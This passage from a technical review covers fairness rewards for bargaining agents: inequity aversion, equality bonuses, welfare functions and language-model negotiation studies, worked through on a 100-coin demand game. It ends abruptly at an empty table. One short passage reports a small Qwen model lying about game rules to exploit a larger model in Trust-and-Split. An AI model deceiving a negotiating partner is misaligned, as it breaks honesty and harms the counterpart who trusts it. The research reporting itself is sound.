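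In all 1,000 runs with the standard version of this learning rule, the agents failed to keep a working agreement. The reward drops suddenly to zero when the demands exceed the total, and a learner near that edge can make a very large jump in the wrong direction. If both of its trial demands fail, it learns nothing. De Jong and colleagues limited the size of the jumps and had the learner treat the lower demand as the better one when both failed. The agents then found an agreement in all 1,000 runs and kept it for 10,000 rounds, at an average of 48.2 units each.

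This result should not be credited to the fairness penalty, because the reward was the same in the failed and successful runs and the agents never used their right to cancel a deal. The agents also began at an equal split in the main experiments. De Jong and colleagues report that other workable starting points made no significant difference, but they don't compare these two-player runs with runs without the penalty. The experiment shows that a suitable reward is no use if the learner can't cope with the sudden drop in payoff when demands exceed the total available.

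Torsell (2026), in *Egalitarianism and Evolution*, makes the missing comparison. Two players divide ten units, and each can demand 2.5, 5 or 7.5. A selfish player cares only about its own units. An inequity-averse player subtracts a fixed weight times the gap between the two payoffs, which is the Fehr–Schmidt reward with equal envy and guilt. Each pair plays 50 rounds and learns by fictitious play, a method in which a player counts its partner's past demands and chooses the best reply to them. The players start with random expectations. Torsell simulated 100,000 runs for each combination of types and weights, with these results for a weight of 0.25:

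| Pair | Runs ending in an equal split | Average units over 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Two selfish players | 82% | 228 each |
| One of each | 90% | selfish 223, inequity-averse 236 |
| Two inequity-averse players | 95% | 234 each |

Two players who split equally can each earn at most 250 units. The inequity-averse players came closer to this than the selfish ones, even though they weren't choosing only to maximise their units. One reason is that an inequity-averse player more often finds 5 to be the best demand, so two of them waste fewer rounds on failed deals. They agree after 2.8 rounds on average, compared with 6.1 for two selfish players. The other reason is that in mixed pairs, the inequity-averse player is more reluctant to accept 2.5. These pairs ended in a split that favoured the inequity-averse player in 7.2 percent of runs and the selfish player in 2.1 percent.

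At weights of 0.5 and above, no mixed pair settled on a split that favoured the selfish player. The threshold formula predicts this, since a weight of 0.5 makes the smallest acceptable share exactly one quarter.

Torsell then let the two types compete. Players reproduce in proportion to the units they earn, and their offspring inherit their type. Because the inequity-averse type earns more against both types, it eventually takes over any very large population that starts with some of it. In simulations with 200 players, it took over 990 of 1,000 populations, including 77 of the 87 that started with 20 or fewer inequity-averse players.

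The advantage nearly disappears in the version closest to the running example. With demands of 4, 5 and 6, selfish players earned 222 units against either type, while inequity-averse players earned 222 against selfish ones and 223 against each other. This is probably because the same weight reduces the reward less when the split is less unequal. In Torsell's main game, a weight of 0.25 halves the reward for accepting the smaller share, from 2.5 to 1.25. With a 6/4 split, the reward falls only from 4 to 3.5. A developer worried about 60/40 conventions would need a larger weight than the one that worked in the main game.

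Torsell cautions that the result covers only two types of player and one kind of game, and that inequity aversion may be a handicap in other games. Torsell's players adjust to each other over 50 rounds, whereas two bargaining agents that meet after training may have fixed strategies and only one round. If their strategies are fixed, they can't benefit from learning faster with a new partner.

### A bonus for equal payoffs

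A developer can also reward equality directly. Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework*, trained pairs of agents on a repeated ultimatum game in which the proposer could offer 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8 of the money. The responder chose the smallest offer it would accept. Each agent kept two sets of estimates, one for money and one for a bonus it earned whenever both players received the same amount. It chose its moves by a weighted average of the two, and the fairness weight is the share given to the bonus estimates.

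Even without the bonus, at a fairness weight of zero, proposers offered half about 85 percent of the time, and responders insisted on half about as often. This agrees with *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026), which describes fair splits emerging among simple learners that value both past experience and future rewards. Any claim that a fairness term makes splits fairer in such a game therefore has to be judged against a high baseline of equal splits.

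With a bonus of 0.2, Zhang and colleagues looked closely at three fairness weights:

- At 0.2, most pairs settled on equal splits, but some settled on the low offer.
- At 0.5, proposers always offered half, but most responders were willing to accept 0.3.
- At 0.8, proposers still always offered half, and most responders again insisted on it.

Surprisingly, responders in the middle case accept the occasional low offer from a proposer that is normally fair, and Zhang and colleagues call them "forgiving". A one-round calculation helps explain the change between the last two cases. At a weight of 0.5, accepting 0.3 is worth 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, while refusing earns the equality bonus, worth 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. At 0.8, accepting is worth 0.06 and refusing 0.16. At the lowest weight, accepting would also be better in a single round, but the game is repeated, and a responder that refuses low offers gives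 a proposer interested mainly in money a reason to raise them.

All the splits at a weight of 0.5 look fair when agents play their training partners, but a greedy proposer from elsewhere could offer the forgiving responders 0.3 and keep 0.7. Zhang and colleagues did not test this pairing. Their result is a good reason to test it, because the training outcomes would not reveal the weakness.

The bonus also goes to players who both receive nothing. When only the bonus counts, a responder has no reason to avoid a threshold of 0.8, even though it makes the usual offer of half fail. All three thresholds became about equally common in that case. In the 100-coin game, two agents that always demand 60 would get nothing but still collect such a bonus in every round. The Fehr–Schmidt reward is better in this respect because it gives zero for a failed deal and 50 for an equal split.

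In a second experiment, only the responder had the fairness objective. The proposer sought only money and could see only its own last offer. When the responder put little weight on fairness, both players settled on the low offer. As that weight rose, the proposer moved to offering half. So one inequity-averse player can lead a selfish one to an equal split, provided the selfish player learns from the other's refusals. Changing what the proposer could see also affected the offers. Without any fairness objective, the original set-up produced mostly fair offers, and the new one produced none.

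### Bargains that last many rounds

When agents bargain repeatedly, the developer has to decide over what period to compare their payoffs. Suppose two agents take turns getting 60 and 40. Their totals are equal after two rounds, but a penalty calculated separately for each round would lower their rewards every time.

In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) used the Fehr–Schmidt formula to compare agents' running totals of reward, in which older rewards count for less. This was an early use of the formula with deep reinforcement learning, and researchers have since trained negotiating agents on the same kind of reward. Groups of five agents played two games about collecting apples. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some players leave the field to clear waste from the water supply. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly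 where fewer are left, so the players must limit how many they pick. In both games a player can fine another, which lowers its own reward by 1 and the other's by 50.

Hughes and colleagues gave some agents only envy and others only guilt, and the two worked in different games. In Cleanup, envy didn't help, but groups of five guilty agents did well, and two of the five regularly cleared waste. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little. Envy helped much more, and even one envious agent in five was enough because it fined players that took too much, though the group lost a large part of its earnings to these fines.

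Guilt worked in Cleanup because an agent that was ahead could reduce its penalty by clearing waste, which created apples for the others. This doesn't carry over to the demand game, where an agent that demands less than its share of the 100 coins creates nothing for its partner. Envy carries over better, with the agent refusing an unequal split instead of fining the other player. An agent that demands 50 when its partner demands 60 gives up the 40 coins it could have had in order to deny its partner 60.

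Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with an envy weight of 5 and a guilt weight of 0.05. In the running example, this envy weight would rule out a 60/40 split, and the guilt weight would have almost no effect. They describe their guilty agents as "quite exploitable" because guilt led to cooperation only when a large part of the group had it.

Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla (2020), in *Loss Aversion Fosters Coordination Among Independent Reinforcement Learners*, studied a game closer to bargaining. Two agents each head for a high or a low reward, and if both go for the same one, neither gets anything. One agent can end up always getting the high reward, or they can take turns. Each agent compared the sum of its last two rewards with the other's, so agents that took turns had equal sums and received no penalty. With an envy weight of 0.5 and no guilt, pairs learned to take turns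 within 10,000 rounds. Without the penalty, reliable turn-taking in the simpler version of the game required more than 100,000 rounds and carefully chosen learning settings.

Some envious pairs kept colliding for the whole run, though Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla suspect that these pairs needed more time. The problem would not show up in the study's fairness score, which counts a pair that never stops colliding as perfectly fair.

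Gemp, Haupt and colleagues (2025) give a clear case of equality without coordination in *Convex Markov Games*. In their version of the concert game, when the pair attends a concert together, the player who prefers it gets 3 and the other gets 2. If they go to different concerts, both get nothing. The researchers added a penalty for any long-run difference between how often the pair attends Bach and how often it attends Stravinsky, then searched for strategies that neither player could gain by abandoning. In all ten trials, each player chose its own favourite 60 percent of the time, whatever had happened the day before.

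The result is equal and meets the fairness standard almost exactly. But because the players vote independently, both insist on their own favourite in 36 percent of rounds (0.6 × 0.6) and both defer in 16 percent (0.4 × 0.4). They therefore go to different concerts in 52 percent of rounds and average 1.2 each. Going to Bach every time would give them 3 and 2, so even the player who prefers Stravinsky would be better off. Taking turns would give them 2.5 each and be just as equal as the strategies they found. The penalty is zero in both cases, so it gives the players no reason to switch to taking turns.

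### Knowing what the partner received

Calculating the Fehr–Schmidt reward requires knowing the partner's payoff. Hughes and colleagues let every agent see the others' running payoff totals. A company training a bargaining agent can do this in its own simulations, but it usually can't see how much a deal is worth to another company.

In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) had each agent learn to predict its own reward from what it saw and did, then apply the same prediction to what its partner saw and did to estimate the partner's reward. In a version of Cleanup, inequity-averse agents that used these estimates produced more than agents that saw the true rewards, and the worst-off agent received more than twice as much. In a version of Harvest, where the estimates were less accurate, agents that saw the true rewards produced the most, but nearly all of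 the extra went to one agent.

The estimate works best when both players value outcomes the same way. If they don't, it measures what the agent would have gained in its partner's place. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) also treats unequal positions as a problem for inequity aversion, and uses the standard formula as a baseline for a method designed for asymmetric games.

This can spoil an agreement in the 100-coin example. Suppose again that each coin is worth half as much to the second player. A first player that judges its partner's gains by its own valuation counts 50/50 as equal. A second player that knows the true payoffs counts 33/67 as equal, since both sides then gain about 33. If each learns to demand the share it counts as equal, they ask for 117 coins in total and get nothing, even if their developers chose the same formula and weights.

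## Rewarding the agent for joint welfare

A developer can train an agent to value its partner's coins, unlike an envious agent, which will give up coins to stop its partner getting more. The training program calculates both players' payoffs after each practice game, combines them with a welfare function such as the sum, the minimum or the product, and gives both learners the result as their reward. After training, the agent acts on what it has learned, so it doesn't need to know its partner's payoff.

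The agent's reward can also include its partner's payoff alongside its own. *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) uses a weighted sum of the two payoffs. This can be written as *u* + *wv*, where *u* is the agent's own payoff, *v* is its partner's and *w* is the weight given to the partner's payoff. An agent with *w* = 0 is selfish, while one with *w* = 1 maximises the sum of the payoffs, which the paper calls prosocial.

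### What each formula rewards

The next table scores each pair of demands in the 100-coin game. All calculations on the 100 coins in this section are illustrations.

| Demands | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 40 | 80 | 40 | 1,600 |
| 40 and 50 | 90 | 40 | 2,000 |
| 40 and 60 | 100 | 40 | 2,400 |
| 50 and 50 | 100 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 50 and 60, or 60 and 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sum of the agents' payoffs is the same for every split that uses all the coins, so it rewards agreement but not fairness. Agents trained on this sum have no incentive to seek the larger share, but agents from separate runs can still learn incompatible conventions, as in the lever game of Hu and colleagues.

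The minimum and the product both favour 50/50, but a pair that has settled on 60/40 may not find it. If the player demanding 60 drops to 50, its partner still gets only the 40 it asked for, and the product falls from 2,400 to 2,000. To raise the product, both demands would have to change together. Reaching 50/50 is easier with the minimum, because the first player can drop to 50 without lowering the score, and its partner then gains by raising its demand to 50.

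The formulas also affect which split the agents reach. Early in training, a selfish learner does better by demanding 60 than 50 if its partner demands 40 in more than 83 percent of games and 50 in the rest. This threshold rises to 86 percent if the reward is the product and 91 percent if it is the sum. With the minimum, demanding 60 is never better. The sum therefore makes a learner somewhat more likely to stay at 50, but only because the learner loses more reward when a deal fails.

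### How soon the agent yields

The choice of formula also changes the yielding threshold. When partners demand either 50 or 60, the threshold is the loss from yielding to a fair partner divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from yielding to a greedy one.

| Reward | Cost of yielding to a fair partner | Gain from yielding to a greedy partner | Yielding threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own coins | 10 | 40 | 20% |
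| Sum | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| Product | 500 | 2,400 | 17% |
| Minimum | 10 | 40 | 20% |

An agent trained on the sum of both payoffs yields soonest because it counts its partner's loss from a failed deal as its own. If it holds out against a greedy partner, it loses 100 points, while a selfish agent would lose only 40. If it yields to a fair partner, it loses ten coins, the same as a selfish agent would, because the fair partner gets 50 either way. An agent trained on the smaller of the two payoffs has the same threshold for yielding as a selfish agent, because the agent that yields always has the smaller payoff and is therefore rewarded for its own coins.

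A developer can choose an intermediate weight *w* on the partner's coins. The threshold is then 10/(50 + 60*w*), which is 12.5 percent when *w* is one half. Envy with a weight of 0.75 raises the threshold to 41 percent.

None of the three formulas gives the agent a reason to refuse a bad deal. If players can demand any whole number of coins and the partner demands 99 out of 100, accepting the last coin earns the agent 100 points under the sum formula, 99 under the product and 1 under the minimum, while letting the deal fail earns zero under all three.

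### Proportional fairness

Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, combine an agent's own reward with a welfare function called proportional fairness, the sum of the logarithms of all players' payoffs. For fixed payoffs, this ranks outcomes in the same order as the product. To put the agent's own reward on the same scale, they take its logarithm too. With two players, the agent's reward becomes

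log *u* + *α* log *v*,

where *α* is the weight on altruism.

They then ask how much altruism it takes to make cooperation stable in a social dilemma such as the prisoner's dilemma. Let *R* be each player's payoff when both cooperate, *T* the payoff for cheating a cooperator, and *S* the payoff of the player who was cheated. Cooperating with a cooperator earns (1 + *α*) log *R*, and cheating earns log *T* + *α* log *S*. If *T* is greater than *R*, cooperation is therefore stable when

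*α* ≥ log(*T*/*R*) / log(*R*/*S*).

The top of the fraction measures the cheater's proportional gain, and the bottom measures the victim's proportional loss. With made-up payoffs of 6 for cheating, 4 for mutual cooperation and 1 for being cheated, the threshold is about 0.29. Without logarithms it would be 2/3, because the cheater gains two points and the victim loses three. Logarithms lower the threshold because they give the victim's 75% loss more weight relative to the cheater's 50% gain.

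This result doesn't carry over to the demand game. Suppose both players demand 40, so that *R* is 40. If one of them demands 60 instead, it gets 60 and its partner still gets 40. *S* therefore equals *R*, the denominator is zero, and no amount of altruism makes the agent keep its demand at 40. The agent should take the extra 20 coins, since they would otherwise go to nobody. Proportional fairness can make 50/50 the best outcome for both agents, but it doesn't make an agent give up a 60/40 convention on its own.

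Logarithms also change how the agent treats the risk of a failed deal. Xu and colleagues assume positive payoffs, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. If a developer adds one coin to every payoff to avoid this problem, the agent yields once about 3 percent of its partners are greedy, compared with 17 percent for the plain product. If the developer instead takes the logarithm of each side's average over many games, the threshold is about 10 percent. The three rewards rank guaranteed splits almost identically, but the agents they produce differ greatly in how easily they yield.

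For games with many steps, Xu and colleagues take the logarithm of each player's expected total reward. During training, this divides every improvement in a player's reward by that player's current expected total. If two players average 60 and 40 coins, an extra coin for the poorer player counts one and a half times as much as an extra coin for the richer one.

One test of the method used seven agents in Cleanup, a game in which agents collect apples but someone has to leave the field to clear waste. When all agents shared the proportional-fairness objective, the group collected about 120 apples per episode, and each agent got a similar share. When their shared reward was the sum of their individual rewards, the group collected only about 40 apples, and just two agents learned to harvest.

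The agents trained to maximise the total produced a third as much as the others. This was a failure of learning, since the larger harvest would also have given a higher total. Xu and colleagues suggest that an agent rewarded for everyone's apples struggles to learn which of its own actions helped. A similar problem may explain why full altruism was also the worst setting for their own method. The group collected the most apples at an *α* of 0.7 and fewer at 0.2, where agents were less willing to clean the river.

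The evidence comes from one game in which apples were fairly plentiful. Xu and colleagues also say that newer algorithms might improve the results for the sum, and they have no proof that their method converges to an equilibrium. Some support comes from Harvest, the game in which apples grow back more slowly if players pick too many. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), agents with both altruistic and fairness preferences kept improving throughout training, while two comparison groups peaked early and then learned to strip the field of apples.

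A welfare function that penalises inequality doesn't guarantee an equal result. In *Beyond Scalar Welfare*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) had four agents share one server. One method they tested was built to maximise a welfare function that gives extra weight to the worst-off. It kept the server busy 99 percent of the time, but on average the best-served agent had a utility of 0.98 and the worst-served had zero.

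### Language models in two splitting games

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* tests summed rewards on language models. One of its games, Split No-Comm, is based on the negotiation game of Cao and colleagues. Two players divide hats, books and balls, and each player values each type of item at 1 or 10 points apiece. Both players can see all the values, and they simultaneously name the quantities they want.

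If the demands for an item exceed the supply, the program scales them down in proportion, whereas a demand game would void the deal. Demands of 60 and 50 out of 100 coins would become about 54.5 and 45.5. Asking for too much is therefore much less risky than in a demand game. A player that asks for all 100 coins gets about 67 if its partner asks for 50.

The other game, Trust-and-Split, has ten coins per round and the same scaling rule. Each player gets a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The players send each other one message and then name their demands. They earn the most together if they are honest about their hands and let the player with the winning hand take all the coins. Over many rounds this is also fair, because each player holds the winning hand equally often on average.

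The researchers first used ordinary reinforcement learning, rewarding each agent only for its own points. Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all became greedy, in these games and in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In Split No-Comm, they asked for as much as possible of every item, even those worth more to the other player. In Trust-and-Split, they reported their hands honestly but then demanded all the coins. Two such agents get five coins each, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5.

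When the researchers rewarded both agents for the sum of their points, the pairs averaged 49.9 out of a possible 50. They also paired these cooperative agents with greedy ones. The table gives the average points per round for the agent in each row, over eight training runs of a small Qwen model.

| Agent | With a cooperative partner | With a greedy partner |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative (summed rewards) | 49.9 | 17.5 |
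| Greedy (own rewards) | 50.6 | 27.5 |

A greedy agent scored only 0.7 points more by exploiting a cooperative partner than by cooperating with it, but the partner scored 32.4 points less. The cooperative agents also gave away more than they had to. They would have averaged 25 points against a partner that always demands all ten coins if they had demanded all ten whenever they held the winning hand and none otherwise.

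Two developers who each cared only about their own agent's points would both choose the greedy agent, since it earns more with either kind of partner. Each would then get 27.5 points, when both could have had 49.9. As a remedy, the researchers propose Advantage Alignment, a training method whose agents cooperate but punish greedy partners.

The game also shows why a developer should decide whether to apply a welfare function to each round or to the long-run total. Within one round of Trust-and-Split, the product of the players' points is highest when they take five coins each, which is what two greedy agents do. Over many rounds, the product is highest when the player with the winning hand takes all the coins and each player averages 50 points. The sum gives the right answer on both timescales, but only because the players' luck evens out. If one player always held the winning hand, maximising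 the sum would leave the other with nothing.

### When only one side has a welfare reward

In the demand game, a company that trains its agent on the sum of both players' payoffs may mostly help greedy partners. Suppose 15 percent of partners demand 60 coins and the rest demand 50. A selfish agent demands 50 and averages 42.5, while an agent trained on the sum demands 40 and always gets it. Fair partners still get 50, but greedy ones get 60 instead of nothing. The average total per game rises from 85 coins to 91.5, while the agent's owner loses 2.5.

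Cao and colleagues found a similar pattern in a longer negotiation over peppers, cherries and strawberries. The two agents took turns making proposals, neither knew what the items were worth to the other, and both got nothing if they ran out of turns. When they could send free-form messages, pairs trained on the sum of their rewards reached 99 percent of the highest possible joint reward, compared with 75 percent for selfish pairs. The prosocial agents used the messages to reveal what the items were worth to them, while the selfish agents sent meaningless messages.

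Prosocial pairs reached 95 percent of the maximum joint reward even without communicating. Cao and colleagues tested silent pairs partly because a pair might score surprisingly well if one agent took everything it valued. A high joint reward can therefore come with a very uneven split.

Selfish pairs that exchanged proposals divided the value roughly equally. But when Cao and colleagues trained a selfish agent in a community of ten, of which one or five were prosocial, it earned between 76 and 100 percent of the most it could get in tests against the prosocial members. It always earned at least 95 percent when it could tell which partner it was facing. A selfish agent can thus learn which partners give way and ask them for more.

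Models not trained on summed rewards can have the same weakness. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* describes a small Qwen model that learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model, in Trust-and-Split. The Qwen model sometimes lied about which hand beats which, and the larger model accepted the lie. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) cites earlier studies in which ethical constraints on language models encouraged cooperation but made the models easier for self-interested agents to exploit.

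In some games, however, an agent can do better for itself by also valuing its partner's payoff. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) studies games in which two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but a hunter who tries it alone does worse than one who hunts a hare. Making just one learner prosocial made the group more likely to reach the good outcome, and so could raise that learner's own long-run payoff. A prosocial learner is more willing to risk the stag hunt because it also values its partner's gain, and its partner then has a reason to join in.

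This works because both hunters want the same outcome. In the demand game, however, one player's generosity can teach the other to demand more. If a selfish partner demands 60 in 15 percent of its early games and 50 in the rest, an agent trained on the sum of both payoffs moves to 40, and the partner's best response becomes 60. A selfish agent would stay at 50, and so would the partner's best response.

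### Fair and aggressive instructions in a traffic negotiation

A developer can also give a language model an objective in its instructions, without further training. Zhou, Chen and Li (2026) did this in *Sharing the Road* with two copies of Google's Gemma 3 12B that bargained over shares of the road. One represented self-driving cars and the other represented cars with human drivers. The researchers told each agent either to get as much road as possible or to seek a division fair to both sides. Their experiment therefore tests assigned objectives, not the effect of a reward in training.

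The agents had up to five rounds, and the value of a deal fell by 10 percent with each round of delay. As in a demand game, they had a deal as soon as their claims added up to no more than the whole road, and any unclaimed space went to nobody. If they never agreed, the program divided the road in proportion to the two kinds of traffic, so holding out was less risky than in the demand game, where both would have received nothing. The table covers the trials in which the agents also received information about traffic and safety, with 135 trials for each pair of objectives.

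| Objectives | Agreement rate | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Both aggressive | 31.9% | 3.77 |
| Only the human-driven side fair | 54.8% | 2.82 |
| Only the self-driving side fair | 83.7% | 1.77 |
| Both fair | 99.3% | 1.10 |

Fair agents agreed far more often but left more of the road unused. When both agents were fair, only 73 percent of their deals used more than four-fifths of the road, compared with 98 percent (42 of 43) of the deals between aggressive agents. Two fair agents can thus both ask for too little, as two players do when each demands 40 coins.

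Aggressive agents did worst when the two kinds of traffic were equally dense, agreeing in only one of 15 trials even though an even split was the obvious compromise. In a trial with unequal traffic, the self-driving side lowered its claim from 85 to 65 percent over five rounds, but the other side raised its own from 30 to 50 percent, so the total stayed at 115 percent. Zhou, Chen and Li (2026), in *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic*, looked for exchanges in which one agent pressed or dismissed the other, which responded by claiming more. These exchanges occurred in all 330 trials that ended without agreement, across every condition, but in only 2.7 percent of the successful ones.

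One fair agent was enough to raise the agreement rate, but the effect depended on which side the agent represented. According to the traffic information, human drivers need more space to be safe, and the fair agent on their side used this to justify larger claims. Without the information, agreement in those trials rose from 54.8 to 70.4 percent. The instruction to be fair left the definition of a fair share to the model, whereas a welfare function in the reward would have had to specify it.

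## An experiment that varied both the reward and the training partner

An agent's reward and training partner both affect what it learns, so an experiment that changes only the reward can't separate their effects. Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023) changed both in *Be Selfish, But Wisely*. They trained six agents to negotiate in written English, then tested them with people and with each other. The agents were small neural networks, far weaker than current language models. They played the original form of Deal or No Deal, with free conversation.

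### The game and the usual training

As in Li and Wellman's version, the whole pool is worth 10 points to each player, and both get zero if they don't agree. Here the pool holds five to seven books, hats and balls, and each player sees only its own values for them. The players chat, and then each enters the division it believes they agreed on. If the entries conflict, both players also get zero.

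Unlike in a demand game, the players can talk before they commit, and a player can give up an item that it hardly values but the other player values a lot. The two scores can therefore add up to well over 10.

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) introduced the game and the usual way of training agents for it. They collected 5,808 conversations between people, about 80 percent of which ended in a deal, and trained a network to imitate them. They then rewarded a copy of this network for the points it earned in negotiations with the original, which stayed fixed. When they let both sides learn, the language drifted away from human English.

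The trained agent beat the imitation model 7.1 points to 4.2. But with people it averaged 4.3 points, less than the imitation model's 4.7, and reached a deal in 67.3 percent of conversations. It tended to rephrase the same demand every turn, and people often took nothing rather than give in.

Chawla and colleagues blame the practice partner, an imitation model that learned from conversations that mostly ended in deals and so agrees to almost anything. In one of their examples, it accepted two books that were worth nothing to it, while the trained agent took everything else and scored 8. When an agent practises with such a partner, talks rarely fail and repeating a demand usually works.

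### Two rewards and three partners

The training had three stages:

1. Train an imitation model on the human conversations.
2. Train two agents with the imitation model as their partner. One is selfish and earns only its own points, as in the recipe of Lewis and colleagues. The other is fair and has the Fehr–Schmidt reward, with envy and guilt weights of 0.75.
3. Train four more agents, combining each reward with each of the two stage-two agents as a partner.

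The experiment paired each of two rewards with each of three training partners, producing six agents. All six started from the imitation model and practised for nearly 16,000 conversations with partners that did not learn. A conversation that reached 20 utterances counted as a failure, and both sides scored zero.

As in the ultimatum game, an agent that is well ahead will give away an item both players value equally if its guilt weight is above one half.

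### Results with people

Chawla and colleagues recruited native English speakers in the United States, and each person negotiated once with one agent. They collected 90 to 103 conversations per agent. The averages below count failed talks as zero.

| Agent's reward | Training partner | Talks that failed | Agent's points | Person's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | Imitation model | 5.2% | 5.99 | 5.72 |
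| Fair | Fair agent | 6.0% | 6.04 | 5.87 |
| Fair | Selfish agent | 5.2% | 5.80 | 5.59 |
| Selfish | Imitation model | 19.8% | 5.58 | 4.70 |
| Selfish | Fair agent | 24.4% | 5.20 | 4.59 |
| Selfish | Selfish agent | 9.7% | 5.90 | 6.18 |

The fair agents rarely failed to agree, whichever partner they had trained with. Among the selfish agents, the partner made a large difference. The standard selfish agent, trained with the imitation model, failed to agree in 19 of 96 conversations. The "doubly selfish" agent, which had a selfish reward and trained with a selfish partner, failed in 10 of 103.

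In negotiations that ended in a deal, the selfish agents averaged 6.79 points and the fair ones 6.28. When failed negotiations are counted as zero, the six agents' own scores don't differ significantly. People were more satisfied with the outcome after negotiating with a fair agent, rating it 4.2 to 4.3 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.6 after the standard selfish agent and 4.0 after the doubly selfish one.

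In nearly 30 percent of cases, the person and the agent entered different deals at the end. Under the game's rules, both would score zero, but Chawla and colleagues attributed the mismatches mostly to mistakes and read the conversations to work out what the two sides had agreed. The failure rates therefore measure whether the two sides reached an agreement in conversation, not whether they entered it correctly. This may partly explain why the standard selfish agent reached agreement with 80 percent of people here, while a similar agent did so with only 67 percent in earlier tests by Lewis and colleagues. If two bargaining programs entered conflicting final demands, nobody would be there to correct the mistake.

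### Results between agents

Chawla and colleagues also ran 388 conversations for every pair of agents. The table shows three of the six agents, and each entry is the average score of the agent named at the start of the row. The fair agent here is the one trained with the imitation model.

| Agent | Against fair | Against standard selfish | Against doubly selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 6.65 | 4.72 | 6.87 |
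| Standard selfish | 8.67 | 1.07 | 5.87 |
| Doubly selfish | 6.85 | 5.68 | 5.88 |

When the standard selfish agent bargained with the fair agent, it scored 8.67 points and the fair agent scored 4.72. Both had the same training partner, so the reward alone produced this gap. The fair agent's envy penalty didn't prevent it, because at a weight of 0.75 a lopsided deal can still be better than none. For example, a deal that gives the fair agent 5 points and its partner 9 is worth 5 − 0.75 × 4 = 2 to the fair agent, and a failed deal is worth zero.

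Two copies of the standard selfish agent averaged only 1.07 points each. They averaged 6.23 when they agreed, so only about 17 percent of their conversations could have ended in a deal. In a sample conversation, both copies kept restating what they needed until they ran out of turns.

The doubly selfish agent got 6.85 points with the fair agent, which got 6.87. With a copy of itself it got 5.88, and by the same calculation the two agreed about 81 percent of the time. Its 5.68 points against the standard selfish agent are weaker evidence, because that agent was its training partner. But it did nearly as well against the selfish agent trained with a fair partner, which it had not encountered in training. It scored 5.49 and that agent scored 5.91.

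*LLMs with Personalities in Multi-issue Negotiation Games* (2024) found a similar pattern in language models given personalities through instructions rather than training. Agreeable agents earned the most overall, but less agreeable ones could exploit them.

### Why failed deals taught the agent to concede

All three selfish agents had the same reward, which was zero for a failed deal. They differed only in how often deals failed during practice. Against an accommodating partner, an agent that repeats its demand usually gets it. Against a partner that also repeats its demands, the conversation reaches 20 utterances and the agent gets nothing, so any concession that produces a deal earns more. The agent therefore learns to concede, even though it is not rewarded for its partner's points.

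An agent may lose few points by conceding. In one conversation, a person valued the only book at 10 points and everything else at zero. The doubly selfish agent first asked for the book, which was worth 2 points to it, then gave it up and asked for the ball and two of the three hats. It scored 7 and the person scored 10. In a similar case, a person offered the standard selfish agent everything except two books, a deal worth 4 points to the agent. It asked for the books again and the person walked away.

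In a demand game every coin has the same value to both players, so no such trade exists. Suppose an agent trains only with partners that demand 60 of the 100 coins. It learns to demand 40, and would still demand 40 from a partner willing to split equally. If it trains only with partners that demand 40, it learns to demand 60. Neither kind of partner teaches it to demand 50. Training with a greedy partner therefore prepares an agent poorly for a single simultaneous demand, where it can't test whether a stranger will lower its demand.

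The experiment also doesn't show that selfish rewards are generally better. Two of the three selfish agents had the highest failure rates with people. The doubly selfish agent scored about as much for itself as the fair agents did, but failed more often. Its pairs had the highest joint score, 12.09 points, but the best fair agent's pairs had 11.91, and this gap is small compared with the standard errors, which were more than 0.4 on each figure. In the agent tests, the doubly selfish agent and the fair agent trained with a fair partner both averaged 6.2 points over all six opponents, including their own copies. The doubly selfish agent had a clearer advantage in its worst pairing, where it averaged 5.5 points, compared with 4.6 for that fair agent.

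The comparison also used only one agent per combination and one choice of fairness weights. Another seed might have given a different ranking, and a fair reward with more weight on envy and less on guilt might have produced an agent that was harder for the standard selfish agent to exploit. Chawla and colleagues did not train a new partner to exploit the doubly selfish agent, so we don't know how exploitable it really is.

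A developer can also directly penalize agents for failing to reach a deal. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) trains sellers on their own gains from a contract, with a fixed penalty when they reach no deal. In the illustrative 100-coin example, a 20-coin penalty would lower the yielding threshold from 20 percent to about 14 percent.

However, an agent can learn to avoid failed negotiations so strongly that it accepts bad deals. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), some deals are worse than no deal, and a model that had learned from examples to refuse them became less selective after reinforcement learning. The paper attributes this to a reward that was zero both for sensibly walking away and for accepting a bad deal.

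### Training with partners that change

Chawla and colleagues suggest that an agent meant to do well for itself with any partner should practise with several kinds, so that it could learn when to hold out and when to concede. They tried this, but training became unstable when the partner varied. One possible reason is that conversations in Deal or No Deal are short, so an agent has little chance to work out what sort of partner it has.

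Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) had more success with modern language models in *IB-RL* by training two agents together, each on its own reward. To stabilize training, they sometimes paired an agent with an older version of its partner, and they updated the two agents at different rates. In a telephone sales task, a run without these measures broke down after about 25 rounds of training.

On Deal or No Deal, they compared these agents with agents trained against a fixed partner. Every agent was rewarded only for its own points. The table gives agreement rates for the larger of two model sizes, with both members of the jointly trained pair. GLM-5.2 is a language model that none of the agents had trained with.

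| Training partner | With training partner | With GLM-5.2 | With own copy |
|---|---|---|---|
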